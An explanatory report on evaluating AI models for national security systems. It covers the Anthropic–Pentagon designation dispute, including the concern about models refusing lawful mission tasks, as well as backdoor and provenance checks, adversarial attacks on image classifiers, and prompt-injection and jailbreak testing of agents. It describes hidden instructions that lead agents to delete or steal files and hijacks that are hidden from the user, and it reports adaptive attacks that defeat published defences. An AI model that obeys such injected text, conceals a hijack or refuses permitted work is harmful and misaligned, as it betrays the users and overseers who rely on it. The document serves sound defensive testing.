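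Anthropic challenged Hegseth's two designations in separate courts. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the challenge to the designation under section 4713 of title 41 of the United States Code went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and the challenge to the one under section 3252 of title 10 went to a district court in California.

The Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Washington court agreed by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, and rejected the claim that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's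 concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

In May, Anthropic's lawyer had told the judges that Hegseth was obliged to try less intrusive measures first. The lawyer said the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

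The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic in August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". Judge Rita Lin found unlawful retaliation, struck down the parallel designation and blocked the order that barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

The September ruling is the latest decision in the Washington case, and the request for rehearing was still undecided on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are only suggestive evidence.

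Whoever wins, the case raises three practical questions for a tester: whether the model refuses lawful tasks that the mission needs, whether it can run without a connection to the supplier, and whether the supplier can change it without the agency's knowledge. A tester can measure refusals through an interface, but the answers to the other two depend on how the agency hosts the model and what the contract allows. Tests of the current model can't show how it will behave after an update.

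Excluding a supplier may not remove its influence. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A threat statement about a supplier should therefore cover the tools used to write the system's code as well as the model inside it.

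### What each kind of access allows

The access a tester has to request depends largely on which culprit they choose to test for. The table lists four kinds of access, which a supplier can grant independently. For example, it might hand over its training logs but refuse to release the weights.

| Access | What the tester can check | What the tester still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Interface alone | Accuracy on clean inputs; resistance to black-box attacks; refusals; guesses at a trigger | The model file; whether the supplier will serve the same model tomorrow |
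| Weights | All of the above on a fixed copy; white-box attacks; signs of a backdoor in the weights; malicious code in the file | How a suspicious behaviour got there |
| Training data | Poisoned or mislabelled examples; doubtful sources | Changes that someone made to the training code or the finished weights |
| Training logs | Whether the developer used the approved data and code; who changed what, and when | Poison in data that the developer had approved; changes by anyone who could also edit the logs |

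Customers can use many commercial language models only by sending text to the supplier's servers and receiving text back. Searching for a backdoor trigger this way is mostly guesswork. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary, there are 10¹² candidates, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to go through them. Suppliers also often limit the rate of queries, and their terms may forbid attacks.

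The interface usually includes more than the model. The supplier may add filters or hidden instructions, so when an attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped it. If the supplier later changes the filter, the old result no longer applies. If the threat statement names the supplier or one of its employees as a possible attacker, testing on the supplier's servers lets that attacker watch the test.

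Contract terms can make testing easier. In supply-chain guidance issued in March 2026, the NSA and its partners suggest audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on using the customer's data for training. For testing, an agency would also want permission to attack the model, a fixed version to test, notice before any update and a list of the training data sources. The continuity requirements cover a supplier withdrawing its service, but not a model refusing a task.

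A secure test environment can overcome some suppliers' reluctance to release their weights. The supplier loads the weights onto isolated machines, and the testers run white-box attacks there but take away only the results. The 2026 defence authorization act already calls for standards for secure environments in which intelligence agencies can test models before they buy. Such an environment doesn't by itself give testers the training data or logs, and the supplier has to agree to use it. An agency can insist on these terms when it is choosing between several similar image classifiers, but it may have to accept less if it wants a particular company's best language model.

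### File checks and provenance

A tester who obtains a model file should check it before running the model. Opening a malicious file can compromise the test computer, and some of these checks take only minutes.

NSA dates its guidance on AI supply-chain risks to 13 March 2026. Agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom issued it jointly. New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes the full text as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. A revision added sections on quarantining data and testing a model's performance, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The guidance is advisory, and each organisation decides which measures come first.

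The first check is for malicious code, because it can run as soon as someone loads the model file. Some common formats store instructions for rebuilding the model alongside its weights, and an attacker can add instructions that install malware. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms and the platforms' security checks missed them. It recommends formats that contain only weights and can't execute code. It finds that these rarely have significant downsides, so an agency can refuse other formats in most cases.

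Even with a weight-only format, an attacker can hide pieces of malware in the weights for another program to reassemble later. Some scanners look for such malware, but according to the guidance, their effectiveness can be hard to verify. Pruning or fine-tuning a model can break up hidden code, but it often makes the model perform worse, and the tester then has to test the changed model again.

The tester next checks whether the agency has the file the developer released. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice nobody can make a second file with the same string. To sign a file M, the developer computes H(M) and uses a secret key to produce a signature s from it. The tester computes the hash of the received file M′ and uses the developer's public key to check it against s. If the check succeeds, M′ is the file the holder of the secret key signed.

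The signature check does not test what the model does. If an insider makes the translation model render "attack" as "exercise" and the company then signs the release, the signature will be valid, and every later check will confirm that the file is unaltered even though it contains the backdoor. According to the guidance, data verification has the same limit, because it confirms that the data match the source but does not detect changes made before publication. A signature protects well against someone who swaps the file on a download site, but it offers almost no protection against an insider, a dishonest supplier or someone who poisons public data.

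An AI bill of materials lists what the developer used to make a model, including the training data sources, along with the model's known limitations. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also calls for tracking provenance, the history of where data and components came from. If someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, an agency with good bills of materials can search them for every system that uses it. But the supplier usually writes the list, and an insider who planted a backdoor would be unlikely to record it.

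A reproducible build offers stronger evidence. The developer releases the components and build instructions, and the user rebuilds the model and compares checksums. This might be practical for the drone classifier. But retraining a large language model would cost far too much, and ordinary training on many processors often doesn't produce exactly the same weights twice.

Under the guidance, organisations should also keep outside data on isolated systems and scan it for malicious content and poisoning before moving it inside. The reference data for performance tests needs protection too. The agency should keep a registry of the exact model versions it has verified, tested and approved, including each version's hash, so that an operator can confirm that the model in use is the one the tester examined.

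### Where the evidence goes in an authorization

The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that hosts it. Only the infrastructure needs an authorization to operate. The model goes through a process called "Assess Only", which produces evidence about its security. The team adds that evidence to the infrastructure's authorization package, an assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official decides whether to approve it.

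The evidence should include where the Department acquired the model, its training background, scan results, security test results and a list of software components. The threat statement, file checks and a record of the tester's access also belong with this evidence. Without that record, an official could easily mistake a clean result from testing through an interface for a clean result from testing the weights.

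Adding a model to an already approved system typically requires no new authorization, although the authorizing official can demand one and should if the risk has changed. This makes updates quick, but replacing one model with another may never prompt a full authorization decision, even though the new model could have a different developer and a different set of people who could have planted a backdoor.

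The guide's tables match threats with security measures. Under model poisoning, the guide describes an attacker who plants a trigger during training. It recommends securing the training environment, procuring datasets carefully and monitoring training. This works when the Department trains the model, but when it buys a finished one, it depends on the supplier to have taken these steps. The guide also relies on scans for publicly catalogued software flaws, but the catalogue will almost never include a backdoor in one model's weights. The guide concedes that there is no single answer to what evidence is sufficient.

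Officials also have reasons to keep the package short. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) reports criticism that the authorization process is slow, duplicative and ineffective. A long list of generic controls may add to the delay without helping anyone find a backdoor, but a threat statement can show which items matter for the system.

NIST is developing more specific guidance called control overlays. A control is a safeguard, such as limiting who can access a system, and an overlay adapts a selection of controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned overlays, which cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

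In its outline of an overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) includes threat modelling, which its standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems omits. The same methods should apply whether an agency or an outside company develops the model. Vulnerability scans should take place at deployment and after significant changes to the model. NIST also proposes adding provenance and integrity checks. It suggests measuring resilience against known types of attack, and expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses their own targets.

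The overlays fit national security systems imperfectly. They assume a moderate-impact system, but a targeting or intelligence system may well rate higher. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption. The outline's worked cases, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, do not resemble a drone classifier facing a military adversary.

The overlays are also late. NIST planned to release a public draft of the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October its project page still had only the January outline. NIST plans to do the overlay for agents last, and aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

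## Testing image and sensor models against manipulated inputs

Suppose the threat statement for the drone classifier names an enemy that wants its tanks classified as buses. To find out how easily the enemy could do this, the tester has to search for the altered image that the model handles worst. Academic researchers developed most of the search methods on digital images, where a program can change each pixel directly. Tests with real vehicles and printed patterns are rarer, and their results disagree.

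### Searching for the worst input

The search applies the worst-case formula for robustness, with a limit ε on the size of the change δ:

max L(f(x + δ; w), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The test needs a limit because the program could otherwise replace the tank with a picture of a bus. The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. A colour image stores a brightness from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue at each pixel, so ε = 8/255 allows the attack to change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, which people barely notice. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same limit allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them.

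Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search method for a tester who has the weights. Training uses the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, to adjust the weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and uses the same calculation to adjust the pixels so that the loss goes up:

1. Start from the photograph of the tank, usually with a little random noise added.
2. Run the model and compute the loss for the correct label, "tank".
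3. Work out for each pixel value whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss.
4. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. This is the "projection".
6. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

For the ℓ∞ norm, steps 3 to 5 amount to

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

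where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. With a limit of 8 levels, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If α is a tenth of the limit, 20 steps cover 16 levels, just enough to cross that whole range. Researchers commonly run 20 or 100 steps, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). If the enemy specifically needs the label "bus", the tester reduces the loss for "bus" instead of increasing the loss for "tank".

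### When the attack is too weak

If PGD finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the search may have failed. Suppose a supplier adds a step that rounds every pixel value to one of a few shades. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the model look robust, but an attacker who pushes enough pixels over a rounding boundary can still fool it.

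AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, guards against this. It has no settings to tune, so a tester can't accidentally weaken it with a poor choice of step size. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists the four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign the image to a particular wrong class. The fourth, Square, alters random square blocks of the image and keeps the alterations that help. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where masking has stopped the others. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In that paper's experiments, FAB and Square did not succeed on any image where the PGD versions had failed, as one would expect from a model without masking.

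A tester can also screen for masking before running the full suite. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a check that caught 11 of 12 known cases, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

Besides masking, a poorly optimised attack can make a model look robust. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) optimised a printed roof pattern to hide vehicles from several models that label every pixel of an aerial image. Against one of them, UPerNet-Swin-T, the pattern worked on 0.5% of vehicles, compared with 0.3% for an unoptimised pattern of the same size. The attack's loss had risen by 8% over 3,000 steps when it should have fallen. After the researchers changed the loss function and the way the program chose ink colours, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

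A tester should plot the attack's loss as it runs, and check that the success rate approaches 100% when the allowed perturbation (ε) is very large. Passing AutoAttack isn't enough, because it is a fixed suite of attacks and a developer can tune a defence to it. For this reason, RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image models, also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence.

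### The best published scores

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, including trucks and aircraft. *Auto-ART* reports that leading models from 2020 and 2021 classified about 66% of its test images correctly under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the current best result from the RobustBench ranking, whose newest entries for this test date from 2024, as 75.28% under attack, by a model that scores 93.6% without one. Even this model therefore misclassifies about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right (18.3 of 93.6 points) because of changes that a person would hardly see.

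Some more recent work aims to make robust training faster. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting* reported 50.45% for a small network trained with a fast method, 0.46 points above the previous best fast method.

Most of these models owe their robustness to adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly. This usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 30 robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture on ImageNet, a harder test with larger photographs and a thousand classes. On average, the robust models scored 8.5 percentage points lower on clean images, and they still got only 46.7% right under attack at half the CIFAR-10 limit.

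For the drone classifier, that could mean mislabelling more buses every day in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen. The official needs both numbers to decide. A limit of 8/255 also probably doesn't describe the real threat, since an enemy on the ground has no access to the pixels.

### Patches, paint and heat

An enemy on the ground has to change the scene in front of the camera. One way is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that may look as strange as the attacker likes but covers only a small area. The pattern has to survive printing, and then distance, glare and a moving camera. Attackers prepare for this by optimising it over many random conditions at once:

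max over p of the average over t of L(f(t(x, p); w), y)

Here p is the pattern, and t is a random combination of size, angle, position and brightness. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of adversarial patches in the California desert. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, attacked four versions of a common object detector. The patches worked very well in digital tests. For a version trained on drone footage of a military Humvee, the larger patch cut average precision (a detection score between 0 and 1) from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71.

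The team then printed patches up to four feet square, fixed them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and hired a drone photographer. They recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

Scale was probably the main reason. One patch covered 160 by 160 pixels of a satellite image, equivalent to a square 48 metres across, but the printed version was only 1.2 metres across. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such attacks, with current methods, don't pose a serious threat to overhead detectors. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because they trained most of their patches without random changes of size. Adding such changes to some patches didn't help, but a state with a larger budget would keep trying.

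Later results are less reassuring but also less clear. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report on 7,351 frames of cars seen from about 40 and 60 metres. In digital tests, strips on the ground around a car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence that an object was there by 85.5%, against 72.6% for a patch on the roof. In physical street scenes the roof patch worked better, lowering confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal. The strips lowered it only to 43% and 75%, perhaps because they are hard to line up with a car. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so it may not be new evidence. The detector may also still find a car when its confidence is lower.

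Shrestha and colleagues measured how much viewing conditions affect the attack's success. In simulation, their roof pattern hid 69.1% of vehicles from one model at 19 to 30 metres, but only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all altitudes, success fell from 28.9% when the camera looked almost straight down to zero beyond 60 degrees from vertical. Light mattered less, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4% from morning to evening. Testing at only one height could therefore overstate or understate the system's vulnerability.

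They also printed the pattern, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed 24 pairs with and without it. The attack never worked in the 21 pairs that matched the simulated altitudes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which drops below 5% only when p exceeds 13.3%, so the experiment can't rule out the simulated rate of 12.1%. The pairs came from only seven camera poses, and if only the poses count as independent trials, the limit rises to about 35%. To show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 299 independent failures and no successes.

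A field test has to vary at least the distance, viewing angle, light, vehicle and position of the pattern on the vehicle. Covering the angles alone takes many images. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used eight elevations and a view every two degrees around the vehicle, for a total of 1,440 views. It did this in a driving simulator and used 1:24 scale models for its physical test. A practical plan would be to search for the worst conditions in simulation, then use the flying time to test those.

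The test also needs a control, a plain or random patch of the same size. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random patch on the roof cut detection accuracy from 56% to 20%, and the optimised patch cut it to 6%. Most of the drop came from covering the roof, but without the control, the tester would have attributed all of it to the optimisation. For the detectors that Shrestha and colleagues tested, the control accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the attack's apparent success.

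Thermal cameras need their own tests because they detect patterns of heat. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that people wearing cold patches evaded an infrared detector 92.59% of the time at distances from 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The effect weakened further away, so it would matter more for a guard post than for a high-flying drone. Adding a second sensor may not solve the problem. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that evaded several detectors combining visible and thermal images, in a test with five volunteers and 5,220 image pairs. Attackers may also use patterns that change. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch for military use that adapts its pattern to its surroundings by changing how strongly it emits heat.

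An enemy may attack an image model without using optimisation. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles in bold stripes, like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, which could hide them from Ukrainian drones that use AI. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes a vehicle unlike anything in the classifier's training images. He expects any one paint scheme to stop working once developers retrain the classifier on pictures of it. Nobody has published a success rate, but a field test that included optimised patches and no painted vehicles would miss a method that an army has already tried.

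### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

AutoAttack can prove that a model is vulnerable, but a model that passes may still fail against other attacks. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input up to a given size can alter the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues published a widely used certification method, randomized smoothing, in 2019.

The system makes many copies of the drone's photograph and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. It classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let p₁ be the probability of the top label under this noise and p₂ that of the runner-up. The answer then can't change for any δ whose ℓ2 size is below

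R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Since 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28 and 10% lies below −1.28, the guaranteed radius for σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 is (0.5 / 2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small change to the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, so a label given to 90% of the old copies can lose only part of that share. In the worst case, the share falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.64 could reduce the share to Φ(0), or 50%, which would allow another label to tie.

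Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "tank", the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.23, which is the largest this test can certify even if the model is more robust.

A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each value by less than half a brightness level. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that changed every value under it by half the range would have an ℓ2 size of about 43, so the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also does not cover a change of camera angle or a visual trigger of that size planted during training.

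The method guarantees that the label stays the same, even if the label is wrong. If the smoothed classifier labels a tank as a bus on 90% of the noisy copies, the method certifies "bus". The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so an agency that tests with smoothing but deploys the plain classifier to save time has no guarantee. Running a thousand copies of every video frame may well be too slow for a drone. Noise this strong also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

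### GARD, Armory and what followed

Government testers don't have to program these attacks themselves. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. When DARPA (2019) announced it, the agency said existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. GARD was meant to find the theory behind the models' weaknesses and produce defences against broad categories of attack.

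The GARD programme's public releases were mainly testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists a testbed called Armory, a toolbox, a dataset for studying physical patches, and a collection of sample defences for researchers to practise on, but no general defence. It is unconfirmed whether DARPA published a final assessment of how far the programme met its original aim.

DARPA (2021) described Armory as a way to test a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Armory draws those attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that GARD helped develop further. Hartnett and colleagues also used ART to make their desert patches. By March 2024, DARPA had transferred new defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems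 from trickery* (2024). The original Armory code was due to be archived that year, and its developers continued with a successor, Armory-library.

The CDAO has its own collection of test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC's tool for adversarial attacks is HEART, a subset of ART that IBM Research adapted for defence testers. HEART sorts attacks by whether someone could carry them out physically, by the kind of change they make, and by whether they need white-box access. It also records details of each assessment and has an interface for people who don't write much code. IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* applies HEART to a defence drone example.

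Another JATIC tool, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), simulates realistic changes in images, such as those caused by the sensor. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how it connects to the other tools through a shared interface, so a tester could measure the drone classifier first under blur and then under attack. Testing both is useful because a model may fail in poor visibility even without an attack. But these libraries contain only existing attacks, so testing an unusual defence still requires an adaptive attack.

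DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moved the work out of the laboratory. It is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Russia's striped trucks are at least an attempt at such an attack, though their effect has not been measured.

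DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month programme with a series of exercises in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team must consider several sensors, including lidar on the ground vehicle and a thermal camera on the aircraft. The team will receive different amounts of information about its targets, so the exercises could show how much an enemy gains from stealing a model's weights. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract for the work, so full results are unlikely before 2027.

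In June 2026 DARPA also asked universities for better ways to measure robustness. Its *AI Forge* research agenda, which it runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls for metrics and benchmarks "credible enough to meaningfully support high-stakes certification and deployment decisions".

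## Testing language models and agents against hostile text

Projected gradient descent works on a photograph because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the loss rises. Words can't be changed in such small steps, and a minor change of wording can alter a language model's answer unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found gradient attacks on text unreliable for this reason, even when the tester has the model's weights. Testers mostly rely on people who write attacks by hand, or on programs that use another language model to draft an attack, see how the target responds and revise it.

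### How to build a prompt-injection test

Suppose the agent on the classified network summarises reports that arrive from outside, and the threat statement names a foreign service that wants the agent to delete a file. The tester sets up a copy of the system with invented files and hides an instruction to delete the file in one of the week's reports. The tester then asks the agent to summarise the reports, and a program checks afterwards whether the file is still there. The tester repeats the run, because a language model can respond differently to the same input, and then tries other tasks, files and wordings.

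AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task", and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

Testers have to put the hostile text where an attacker could put it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, that replayed 85 real agent sessions and placed injections only where an outsider could plausibly write. For the classified agent, an incoming report is one such place. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to the government from the think tank FDD, points out that an attacker can use an external document or email and needs no access to government systems.

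The translation model has no tools, but an intercepted message could contain an instruction to leave out a paragraph. The tester can put a place name in that paragraph and check whether the name appears in the translation.

A test should also record whether the user would notice the attack, because an analyst who receives a normal summary has little reason to read the agent's logs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which a program checked, in most scenarios, whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the agent's final reply hid it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls a hijack that leaves no trace in the reply a "covert" success, and finds that covert success depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards.

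The tester also needs to run the agent on harmless documents, because an agent that refuses to open any document would resist every injection and be useless. Some of these documents should contain legitimate instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday, so that the tester can measure how often a defence blocks ordinary work.

### How a jailbreak test differs

Unlike a prompt injection, which comes from an outsider, a jailbreak comes from the user, so testing for it doesn't require a simulated office. The tester sends the model a list of forbidden requests, first plainly and then reworded or wrapped in a jailbreak, and counts how many it answers.

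Scoring is harder because the harm is in the text. A model may appear to comply but write something useless. Testers usually have another model judge the answers, but Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these judges too. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on two Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed tricks for disguising a request almost always failed. The strongest adaptive search, which tries many rewordings and pursues the promising ones, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests, or about 900. A majority vote of three judge models determined whether an attack succeeded. The revised version of the paper tested a third model and required four of five judges to agree, so the rates in the two versions aren't directly comparable.

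Jailbreak resistance probably matters less than injection resistance for most classified systems, because the users have clearances and the agency may want answers that the public version of the model refuses to give. Jailbreak resistance matters more if the agency relies on the model's own rules to stop insiders from misusing the agent, for example to attack other computers on the network. A good jailbreak score doesn't show that the agent will ignore a command in a document, because the command may be to do something ordinary, such as delete a file.

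### CAISI's agent-hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on the AgentDojo framework. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

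CAISI then wrote new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The team developed them on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system or what its users will ask.

CAISI added more serious injection tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Across five injection tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but the tasks differed widely in both success rate and harm. One task was to send a harmless email, and another was to steal a user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. For the classified agent, the official should ask for a separate rate for each harmful action, because an average can fall when the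 tester adds difficult attacks that would do little harm.

These figures are a poor guide to the rate on a classified network today, since the model is old and the environment was simulated office software. The increase from 11% to 81% is more useful. If a supplier reports a low rate against a public set of attacks, the tester still has to measure the rate against attacks designed for that model.

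### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Suppliers often add a defence around the model or train the model to resist injections. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Attack success rates for most of these had originally been reported as near zero. The researchers chose an attack for each defence and adjusted it until it worked. Their automated attacks generated a prompt, scored the response and used the score to choose the next prompt.

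| Kind of defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective prompt | Above 95% success against all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% against three, 71% against PIGuard |
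| Secret checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Runs a hidden test to see whether the text has redirected the model | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case; up to 95% against MELON |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The team tested different defences on different benchmarks, so readers can't use the table to rank them. The filters still stop some careless attackers, but officials should not treat a filter's published score as an estimate of what a foreign intelligence service could achieve.

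The attackers had advantages that the foreign service might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A service that sends documents into an isolated network usually sees no response, but if the agency uses a commercial filter, the service could practise on its own copy. Keeping a defence secret may help, but the search still beat MELON 76% of the time without being designed around it, compared with 95% once the attackers used full knowledge of it.

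The team also ran a competition with over 500 people. Together, the human attackers broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it pools the best efforts of many people against one program. Still, a test that used only the program would have missed weaknesses in almost a third of those scenarios.

### Results on newer models

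In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

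The attack success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are not a reliable upper bound for a national security system. They call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But a state could spend longer than three weeks and hire better attackers than a $40,000 prize fund attracts. The rates also count every exploratory attempt in the denominator, while a real attacker could experiment in private and send only the version that worked best.

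The researchers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A foreign intelligence service could so develop an attack on the most resistant model it can buy, then use it against a classified agent whose model it doesn't know. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models weren't consistently more robust, so an agency can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

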